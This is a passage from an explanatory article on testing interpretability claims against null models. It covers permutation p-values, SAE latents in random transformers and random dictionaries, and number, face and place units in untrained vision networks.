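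The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave out the added 1 and can return a p-value of zero. A zero is particularly harmful before a multiple-testing correction, because it is below every threshold however many tests the researchers have run. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact for tests that shuffle labels, including that the shuffles are all different and none reproduces the original assignment. Researchers often choose 19, 99 or 999 random draws because these numbers make the false positive rate exactly 5 percent at a threshold of 0.05, as *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains.

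In the invented example, the researchers make 99 re-randomized networks, train an SAE on each, and have the labeler sort 1,000 latents from each SAE. They test the four named categories for an excess in the trained network:

| Category (invented example) | Trained network | Mean of null networks | Null networks with at least the trained share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 40% | 65% | 99 | 1.00 |
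| Syntax | 20% | 5% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Topic | 25% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning | 5% | 2% | 7 | 0.08 |
| Unclassified | 10% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

With four tests, the Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the next with 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Syntax and topic both pass. Reasoning fails at the third threshold, 0.05/2, or 0.025, and would also have failed at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

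Single-token latents, the largest category in the catalogue, are even more common in random networks than in the trained one, presumably because random networks pass along each token's identity without doing much else with it. Some of the trained network's single-token latents may still reflect something it learned, but their number is not evidence of that.

The shares also depend on each other, because they have to add up to 100 percent. The trained network has 25 points fewer single-token latents, so its other categories must together gain 25 points. The researchers can check for this effect by leaving out the single-token latents. Of the remainder, syntax makes up 33 percent in the trained network and about 14 percent in the null networks, so its excess is not just a side effect of the drop in single-token latents. For reasoning, the figures are 8 and 6 percent. If reasoning had kept its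 null share of the remainder, it would still have risen from 2 to 3.4 percent of all latents, which accounts for nearly half of its apparent excess.

The p-value for reasoning is itself uncertain, since it depends on which 99 networks the researchers happened to draw. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structure that uses the same kind of test, gives a formula for the variance, and its square root is

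$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.027$$

With unlimited null networks, the p-value could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.13. The researchers therefore have no good evidence either way on whether training increased the share of reasoning latents. They could settle this with more null networks, but they should choose the number in advance rather than add networks until the result is significant.

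### The cost of null networks

Training 99 extra SAEs takes a lot of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU, for each SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At that rate, the null networks in the example would take about 50 days on one GPU. The small SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues took less than an hour each on a cheaper GPU, which would reduce the total to about four days. The labeler would also have to describe and sort 99,000 more latents.

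It is tempting to train one SAE on one null network and resample its latents instead. In the example this would give the wrong answer. Suppose the null network had the average reasoning share of 2 percent. With 1,000 latents from each network, the standard error of the difference from 5 percent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.008$$

The 3-percentage-point difference would be 3.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The researchers would report that the model had learned reasoning features.

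Resampling latents measures how precisely the researchers know the share in one SAE. It cannot measure how much the share changes when they draw new random weights, train a new SAE and run the labeler again. Resampling the input texts has the same limitation. In the example, the share varies widely between null networks. If every null network had a true share of 2 percent, a sample of 1,000 latents would typically miss it by only about 0.4 points, and practically none would reach 5 percent, but seven of the 99 did. The networks must therefore differ, or the SAEs and labels that the researchers got from them must.

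Using few null networks is a poor way to save money when testing several categories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test controls false positives for any number of null networks, and that 20 are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. This works for researchers who have committed to a single claim. With four categories and the Holm correction, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0125 or lower for any category to pass, which takes at least 79 null networks. With 19, no category could pass, however large its excess.

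Researchers can also use a smaller SAE or fewer texts, provided they make the same change for the trained network. If they use a smaller SAE, the result applies to that SAE, and the share of latents in each category may differ from the larger one. They should not apply the trained network's SAE to the random networks. That SAE was fitted to the trained network's activations, so its latents could look meaningless on random networks for that reason alone, and almost any category would appear to depend on training.

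### Whether a random network is too easy to beat

A network with random weights can't complete a sentence, so showing that a trained network differs from it may seem pointless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing such artifacts "a low bar".

Trained networks often fail to outscore randomly initialized ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy. The trained model's SAEs did much better on most of the measures that use known concepts, but only slightly better on auto-interpretability scores. They did worse on targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the latents for one concept disrupts a classifier for that concept without disturbing the others. How easy it is to outscore a random network depends on the measure, so researchers have to run the comparison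 to find out.

Beating the random network, on the other hand, proves fairly little. The 15-point excess of syntax latents in the invented example shows that something about the learned weights leads the labeler to say "syntax" more often. It doesn't show that the latents respond to grammar, since many of them might respond to word endings that usually accompany it. Incompatible explanations can pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a toy network that copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict the output perfectly, so both would beat a random network. To tell them apart from the full explanation, an experimenter has to set each node separately and watch the output.

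A stricter comparison uses a null model that keeps the feature behind the most plausible rival explanation. For topic latents, one rival explanation is that the embeddings already place words like "court" and "statute" close together. Re-randomized networks lack those embeddings, so finding a larger share of topic latents in the trained network doesn't rule this explanation out. It would if the null networks kept the trained embeddings and only their other weights were random. If topic latents made up 24 percent of all latents in those networks and 25 percent in the trained network, training the later layers would have added almost nothing to the category's size.

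*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used this stricter comparison to test whether Pythia-160m represents geography. The experimenters trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in location, so every layer would have seemed to represent geography well if the baseline had been guessing. After the same embeddings passed through random layers, the probes still accounted for about 38 percent at the final layer. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly at first, but by the final layers the difference was far larger than the variation among 100 random networks. The later layers therefore contributed to the predictions, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

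A failure to beat a strict null model also needs careful wording. When the same experimenters trained probes to recognize parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers did significantly better than random copies of the network. The other layers still contained a great deal of information about parts of speech, because much of it comes from the identity of the tokens and survives random layers. The result is even easier to misread when the null model keeps the trained embeddings, since those are also a product of training. If topic latents were as common in that null model as in the trained network, the trained network could still have learned the topics, but in its embeddings and not in the layers above.

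## Labeling pipelines run on random transformers and random dictionaries

Two studies have tested parts of a labeling pipeline on null models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, while Korznikov and colleagues used a trained transformer but froze parts of the SAE at random values. Both studies scored descriptions of individual latents. A labeler usually sorts such descriptions into categories, but neither study did this step.

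### Random transformers

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose initial, untrained weights are public, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
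| Re-randomized, random embeddings | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Untrained | Initial | Initial |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

They trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each sampled layer of each version. The sampling ranged from every layer in the smallest models to every fourth layer in the largest. They used TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of latents, here 32, to be active on each token. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions.

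The labeler, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. It then used the descriptions in a test called fuzzing. Each test passage has some tokens marked with special characters. In some passages the marked tokens activated the latent, and in others they did not. Llama classifies each passage as correctly or incorrectly marked, using only the description. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

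In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, and only the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues list individual scores for 16 latents from each version, two from each of eight layers. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomized versions, 0.84 for the untrained one and 0.49 for the control. With so few latents, each of the first four averages is uncertain by about 0.03, so their order means little.

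The overlap doesn't seem to come from one choice of settings. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 times the layer's width. The score can still detect a badly trained SAE, even though it may hardly change when the transformer is untrained. When the team trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens, the scores fell sharply in the later layers.

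### Latents for single tokens

The control shows that Llama can't score well on latents whose activity has nothing to do with the text. In the other four versions, a given token always enters the network as the same embedding. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the embedding is still part of it many layers later, even if all the layers are random. An SAE can then learn a latent for that token, and a description that names the token will predict the latent's activity very well.

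To test whether the random networks' latents were of this simple kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. This token entropy is 0 if a single token accounts for all the activation, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The averages for the same 16 latents per version are best read relative to one another:

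| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean AUROC | Mean token entropy, layers 0–8 | Mean token entropy, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Re-randomized, random embeddings | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

In the early layers, the trained model's latents are about as token-specific as those of the random networks. In later layers, the trained model's latents respond to a much wider range of tokens, while the random networks' latents do not. Heap and colleagues' plots of larger samples show the same divergence.

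High entropy combined with a high score is a better sign of learning than high entropy alone, which the control also has in every layer. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model was active on parts of celebrities' names, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures for individual latents and found a group like this one in the trained model. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had lower scores.

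The descriptions could mislead someone who uses them to sort latents into categories. In the untrained network, one latent was active on the word "rules", and Llama described it as "References to established guidelines, regulations, or standards". A reader of that description would probably file the latent under a topic such as law, although it belongs under single-token. In a re-randomized network, a latent described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" was active on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in French words like "découvrir". That description still had an AUROC of 0.95, so even a high-scoring description may be unsuitable for sorting.

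Llama also described the control latents, whose activity was unrelated to the text. All 16 of the listed descriptions mention parts of speech, function words or punctuation. This looks like an effect of the labeler prior, with Llama defaulting to grammar when the passages had no pattern to find. Researchers who sorted these latents by description without scoring the descriptions could classify all 16 as "syntax" latents.

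### How random layers keep or add structure

This can only happen if a random network preserves differences between tokens, as it does in the toy models described earlier. Heap and colleagues also tested whether an SAE can recover sparse features from a mixture. They generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE's directions matched the true ones almost perfectly.

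Heap and colleagues then tested whether real embeddings have this kind of structure. Since nobody knows the true features of an embedding, they measured how sparse an SAE's codes could be while still reproducing a given share of the variance. GloVe vectors, an older set of word embeddings, allowed sparser codes than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, but the difference was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing the GloVe vectors and the noise through a random two-layer network made both easier to code sparsely.

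Random layers may therefore add sparsity as well as preserve it, but the interpretability scores must come mostly from preserved sparsity. A network can turn noise into sparse activations, but the resulting latents would be unrelated to the words, as in the control, so no description could predict them. Added sparsity could at most help the SAE separate tokens that the embeddings already distinguish.

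### Earlier comparisons with random networks

The appendix to Bricken and colleagues' study reports that latents from a random one-layer transformer had a higher median auto-interpretability score than latents from a trained one. Bricken and colleagues made the random network by shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps every individual weight but destroys their arrangement. They trained an SAE on it, had Claude describe the latents, and measured how well Claude could predict activations from the descriptions. Heap and colleagues cite the study as having found that these scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones effectively, but the appendix result is closer to the opposite.

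The reason was again single-token latents. Bricken and colleagues called a latent single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random network had more of these, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the random network's scored about as well as the trained network's individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for some of the random network's latents, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

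An average can hide such a difference completely. In the invented example, 40 percent of the trained network's latents were single-token, compared with 65 percent in the average null network. Suppose that single-token latents have a mean AUROC of 0.95 in both, and that the other latents average 0.80 in the trained network and 0.70 in the null networks. The overall averages are then

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.86$$

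$$0.65 \times 0.95 + 0.35 \times 0.70 \approx 0.86$$

The trained network's other latents are clearly easier to describe, but its smaller share of easy single-token latents cancels this advantage in the overall score. Comparing scores separately for latents with low and high token entropy would reveal the advantage.

Two of Bricken and colleagues' other measures did favor the trained network. In one, a researcher rated latents without knowing where they came from. The rating gave points for effects on the output, which lowered the scores of the random network's single-token latents. The other measure tested whether Claude could tell from a description of a latent which tokens it makes more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained network and 50 percent, or chance, for the random one. This result is almost inevitable, because nothing makes random output weights match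 what activates a latent. It still shows that a measure that includes a latent's effects can distinguish networks that look alike when judged only by what activates their latents.

Model size may also matter, but the results don't vary consistently with it. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained versions was smaller for larger models. They suggest that larger dictionaries allow more specific latents, which are easier to describe. However, when they shrank the dictionary for Pythia-1B from 64 times the layer's width to twice the width, and allowed only four active latents per token, the scores stayed similar. Bricken and colleagues used an even smaller network, with a single layer, and its random version had a higher median than the trained one.

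In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Because the state of the board is known after every move, they could check latents against facts such as "there is a knight on F3" without a labeler. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen's group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights.

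Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely and has its own word, so sparse structure in the input lines up with meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides some support from Othello. In the higher layers of an Othello model with 128 dimensions, the number of active latents sometimes approached 128, whereas Bricken and colleagues typically found 10 to 20 in a layer of 512 neurons. This shows that games can produce dense features in a trained model, but not how a random network would handle games.

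The choice of measure probably matters at least as much. Whether a knight is on F3 depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that responds to a single token can't track it, however easy the latent is to describe. *SAEBench* provides similar evidence outside games. In Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, the trained version had a clear advantage over the random one on known concepts but only a slight one on auto-interpretability. The random version did better on targeted probe perturbation, but that result may be misleading because the classifiers in that test start from much lower accuracy on a random network.

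### Random dictionaries

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder holds the dictionary of directions. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and restricted one half of the SAE at a time:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
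- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines what activates each latent. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If standard evaluations measure what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. Korznikov and colleagues summarize their results as near ties: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The detailed results for one type of SAE, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, show how the baselines differ:

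| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the layer's activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can tell them apart from that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the experimenters change latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

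The frozen decoder nearly tied with the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder tied on editing but did worse on probing. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, trained SAEs were significantly better than a baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the 19 in which trained SAEs were not significantly better are weak evidence that the baselines were equally good. The baselines came surprisingly close, but "match" overstates the results as a whole.

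As Korznikov and colleagues also explain, the probing result occurs because a few of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. The result therefore provides little evidence about the typical latent, which matters more to a category scheme.

Some of the editing scores are even less informative, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by failing on the intended fact and succeeding on the others. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485, close to the trained SAE's 0.527. A near tie around 0.5 may only mean that neither dictionary was very useful for editing.

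The interpretability test most resembles a labeling pipeline. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE, using up to 15 strong examples of each. It then used each description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent, half of which did. In the direct comparison, the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. The frozen encoder did far worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

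We would expect this gap if the test works. The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its high score does not show that random activation patterns are interpretable. Freezing the encoder tests that directly, and most of the resulting latents failed to reach a good score. Still, 30 percent is a lot for latents with random encoder weights, and some of their descriptions sounded quite abstract. A researcher who showed only the best examples could make such a dictionary look convincing.

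### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds strict, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. At that limit, the new direction d is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely. Suppose the model represents some feature along a direction f. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, r and f will be almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. By turning u towards f, training can raise the similarity between d and f to about 0.6.

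A calculation by Korznikov and colleagues doesn't rule out such learning. They show that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This means a soft-frozen direction almost never reaches a given feature exactly, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6. They also infer that the SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments", but a turn of 37 degrees is not a small adjustment in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

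The paper's own test of stricter limits suggests that partial learning matters. When each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, it can turn by only 18 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a chosen feature. An SAE trained under this limit explained 69 percent of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing, compared with 43 percent and 0.56 when the directions could not move from the same kind of random start. The small turn closed over half of the gap to the fully trained SAE in explained variance and about three quarters of the gap in editing. Probing did not improve, which fits the idea that its scores depend mainly on having many latents to choose from.

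The soft-frozen decoder is therefore closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because they had noticed that an ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, out of a final 0.86, in the first 5 percent of training, while most of its directions were still close to their starting values. They hypothesize, but do not claim to have confirmed, that SAEs generally get most of their performance this way. If so, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual directions come from the model.

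### Dictionaries tested on known features

To test whether SAEs recover the true feature directions, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if any latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

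When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the task was solvable. The three other types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the other types 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

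Real features are probably less independent than these, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language models, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. But the bias towards common features directly undermines estimates of a category's share. If steps of inference are rarer in text than particular words or subjects, an SAE could miss most of a model's reasoning features and still reconstruct its activations well. The 5 percent in the invented example would then be the share among the features the SAE found, and the share in the model could be much higher.

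### What a tie means for a category

A random dictionary still reads activations from a trained transformer, so a tie between trained and random dictionaries means something different from a tie between trained and random transformers. Suppose, in the invented example, that topic latents make up 25 percent of the latents in the ordinary SAE, 24 percent with a frozen decoder, and 10 percent with a re-randomized transformer. The gap between 25 and 10 percent would suggest that training the transformer made topics easier to find. The near tie between 25 and 24 percent would only show that the SAE could find them without learning its decoder directions. Researchers could still study topic latents, but they would have no grounds for calling those directions the model's own units.

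Heap and colleagues object to using average auto-interpretability scores as proof that features are interesting. They state that they are not claiming SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random transformer contains. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing it with them on each measure separately.

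Neither study provides enough null models to test a category's share. Heap and colleagues report results from five random seeds only for Pythia-70M. Each version of that model took about an hour on one A100 GPU, so 99 null networks would take about four days. For Pythia-6.9B, at 70 hours per version, they would take more than nine months. Testing only the small model instead would be risky, because the scores of random networks rise with model size, and a category that scores clearly higher than them at 70 million parameters might not at 6.9 billion.

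## Number, face and place units in untrained vision networks

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both used a language model to describe units, so some of their results may reflect how that model tends to describe things. Vision researchers have compared trained and untrained networks using categories from neuroscience, which they assign with a fixed statistical test. Neuroscientists found brain cells that respond to a certain number of items, to faces or to an animal's location, and researchers can apply similar tests to the units of an artificial network. The test applies the same criterion to every unit, although people chose the test and the images with a category in mind.

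Researchers have reported number, face and place units in untrained networks. The test may be too loose and count units that don't belong to these types. Alternatively, the test may be sound, and the architecture may produce such units without training. The units may also exist but be unnecessary, because other units carry the same information. These three conclusions require different evidence, and the studies don't always distinguish between them.

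### Number units

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition* (2019), Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder trained a convolutional network to name the main object in a photograph. They then showed it images of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer.

More dots usually cover more of the image and sit closer together, so a unit that responds to area or density could look as if it responds to number. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of images. In the first, the dots varied randomly in size and spacing. In the second, total area and density stayed the same regardless of the number of dots. The third used different shapes and kept the outline around the group constant. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images.

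A two-way analysis of variance split the variation in each unit's activity into effects of the number of dots, the image set and their interaction (a preference for certain numbers that changes from set to set), plus a random remainder. A number unit had to show a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) and no significant effect of the image set or the interaction.

In total, 3,601 units passed, or 9.6 percent. Each was most active for one preferred number and less active for numbers further away, much like neurons in monkeys. Multiple testing can't explain this many. If the units' activity were pure noise, the expected share would be about

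$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0098$$

or roughly 370 units.

Kim, Jang and colleagues, in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), found number units in AlexNet with random weights. According to KAIST, their university, the tuning comes from combining units whose activity steadily rises with number and units whose activity steadily falls. If one signal rises and then levels off, and another starts falling only at higher numbers, a unit that adds the two will be most active in between.

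The untrained version of the 2019 network had more number units than the trained one. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) reports that 12.8 percent of the network's units passed the test when its weights were random. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) used images of zero to four dots and found 16.9 percent before training and 10.5 percent after. The share of number units is therefore not evidence that learning to recognize objects created them.

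### Why number units disappeared in larger tests

Zhang and Wu also repeated the analysis with more images. In the trained network, the share of number units fell to about 2 percent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share fell rapidly in the untrained network too. They concluded that 336 images were far too few for a layer with so many units, and that the network had no number sense.

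This explanation is incomplete. The number of units doesn't affect any single unit's chance of passing, and if the units' responses were pure noise, about 1 percent would pass however many images the researchers used. A share of zero means that the units respond to something that makes them fail the test.

The likely cause is the requirement that the image set have no significant effect. A larger sample makes smaller effects significant, so this requirement becomes harder to meet with every added image. Take an invented unit that responds strongly to number but also, very slightly, to the style of the dots. How easily the test detects the slight effect depends on

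$$\lambda = N f^2$$

where N is the number of images and f² is the variance between the three sets divided by the random variance. If f² is 0.02, the unit's prospects are as follows:

| Images per combination | Total images | Chance that the invented unit shows no significant effect of image set | Share of number units found in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | about 60% | 9.6% |
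| 20 | 960 | about 7% | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | practically 0% | 0% |

The invented unit stops meeting the criterion about as fast as the real ones did, although its response to number never changes. The larger tests therefore show only that dot style has some effect on the units' responses, and the units could still respond to number. The criterion misses real effects of style when there are few images and rejects units for trivial effects when there are many. A better rule would compare the sizes of the effects, for example by requiring number to explain at least ten times as much variance as the set and the interaction together.

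Units can pass the test with 100 images per combination if a network has learned to ignore style. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to report the number of dots, and about 60 percent of its units still passed. But when the dots varied in size by 50 percent more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent, and no units passed. The label "number unit" was therefore accurate only for a certain range of images, even in a network trained on number.

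The criterion also groups units that behave quite differently. Nasr and Nieder found that number units in the untrained network tended to prefer the lowest or highest number shown, which suggests that many simply increased or decreased their activity as dots were added. About a third preferred zero, compared with a fifth in the trained network. The untrained units' average responses were also much less consistent, with a standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.043 after training. Training on objects seems to have left fewer number units but made their tuning more reliable.

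The resemblance to monkey neurons is weaker evidence. Zhang and Wu obtained similar curves from untrained networks, and the method of analysis produces part of the similarity. If researchers group units by the number at which their activity peaks and average each group's responses to the same images, the average will peak at that number even if the responses are noise.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks and humans*, found a difference between trained and untrained AlexNet when they measured a whole layer, the 1,000 output units. In the trained network, the units' average activity rose and varied less from picture to picture as the pictures contained more items. The untrained network did not show this pattern.

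### Face units

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested AlexNet with random weights on 200 images each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The categories were matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The paper counted a unit as a face unit if it responded more strongly to faces than to each other category, at p < 0.001 without a correction for multiple tests.

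Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.6 percent) in the last convolutional layer passed. About 22 units would pass a single comparison at this threshold by chance, and requiring them to pass several should reduce that number. The missing correction therefore doesn't explain the result.

The face units responded less to images that kept the texture of faces but not their arrangement, and they responded to faces from other collections. They made up only 0.008 percent of units in the first convolutional layer and became more common with depth. Their number changed little when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5 to 200 percent of its usual value. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that an architecture can produce a type of unit without training, because a few layers of random filtering created units that were almost absent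 after one layer.

The architecture did not favor faces in particular, though. One comparison found 465 face units, 772 horn units and only 7 hand units. When Baek and colleagues tried 1,000 categories of photographs, they found selective units for 39. Categories whose images produced similar activations in the random network tended to have more of these units, with a correlation of 0.59. They suggest that objects with a simple, consistent shape are more likely to get their own units. The data therefore help determine which types of unit appear.

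To compare how strongly units prefer faces, they used an index that measures the size of the difference:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{face}} - \bar{R}_{\text{nonface}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{face}} + \sigma^2_{\text{nonface}})/2}}$$

Here R̄ is the unit's average response to each kind of image and σ² is the variance of its responses. Unlike statistical significance, this index doesn't automatically increase with the number of images. Training on photographs with added faces raised the index but reduced the number of face units, so counting units alone would miss the improvement, as it would for number units. Training on photographs without recognizable faces lowered both the index and the number of face units.

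Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct…*, dispute the claim that untrained networks contain such units. They looked for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, and required a t statistic, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, above 7 in every comparison. This is much stricter than Baek and colleagues' threshold, which corresponds to a t of about 3.3. They then checked the selected units on a separate collection of images.

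Trained networks reliably contained face, body and scene units. None of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for all three types. Several had no qualifying units, which suggests that others had a few. With the threshold lowered to 3, more units qualified, but their preferences did not consistently hold for the new images.

The stricter threshold suggests that face units in untrained networks are weak, but it can't establish that they are absent, because any high threshold will remove weakly selective units whether or not their preference is real. The failure of the units' selectivity to carry over to new images is stronger evidence against face units, and it conflicts with Baek and colleagues' finding that their units also responded to new faces. Both groups tested AlexNet, so a difference in architecture can't fully explain the disagreement. Running both criteria on the same random networks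 and the same new images would show whether it comes from the threshold or the images.

Even the strict criterion reveals little about the rest of a unit's behavior. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 natural images in eight people and in trained networks. After correction for measurement noise, the average response of the brain's face area was nearly identical from person to person, with a median correlation of 0.98. The networks' face units matched it much less well, and even the best network fell short by 0.32. The face units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. A unit can therefore respond most to human faces in a test with six categories and still respond to natural images differently from the brain area with the same label.

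### Place, head-direction and border units

In an animal's brain, place cells are active when the animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near the edge of its enclosure. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (2024), Luo, Mok and Love looked for similar units in networks designed to recognize objects. They built a virtual laboratory in which a simulated animal could stand at any of 289 points on a square grid and look in 24 directions. They ran the resulting 6,936 views through two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. They tested two versions of each network, one trained on photographs and one with random weights.

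They adapted three rules from earlier studies:

- **Place:** the unit's map of activity across the area contains at least one active patch, or field, covering between 10 pixels of the map and half the area.
- **Head direction:** each direction gets an arrow whose length is the unit's average activity when the animal faces that way. The length of the average arrow is the unit's score.
- **Border:** the unit's activity near one of the four walls is sufficiently higher than its activity in the center, giving a border score above 0.5.

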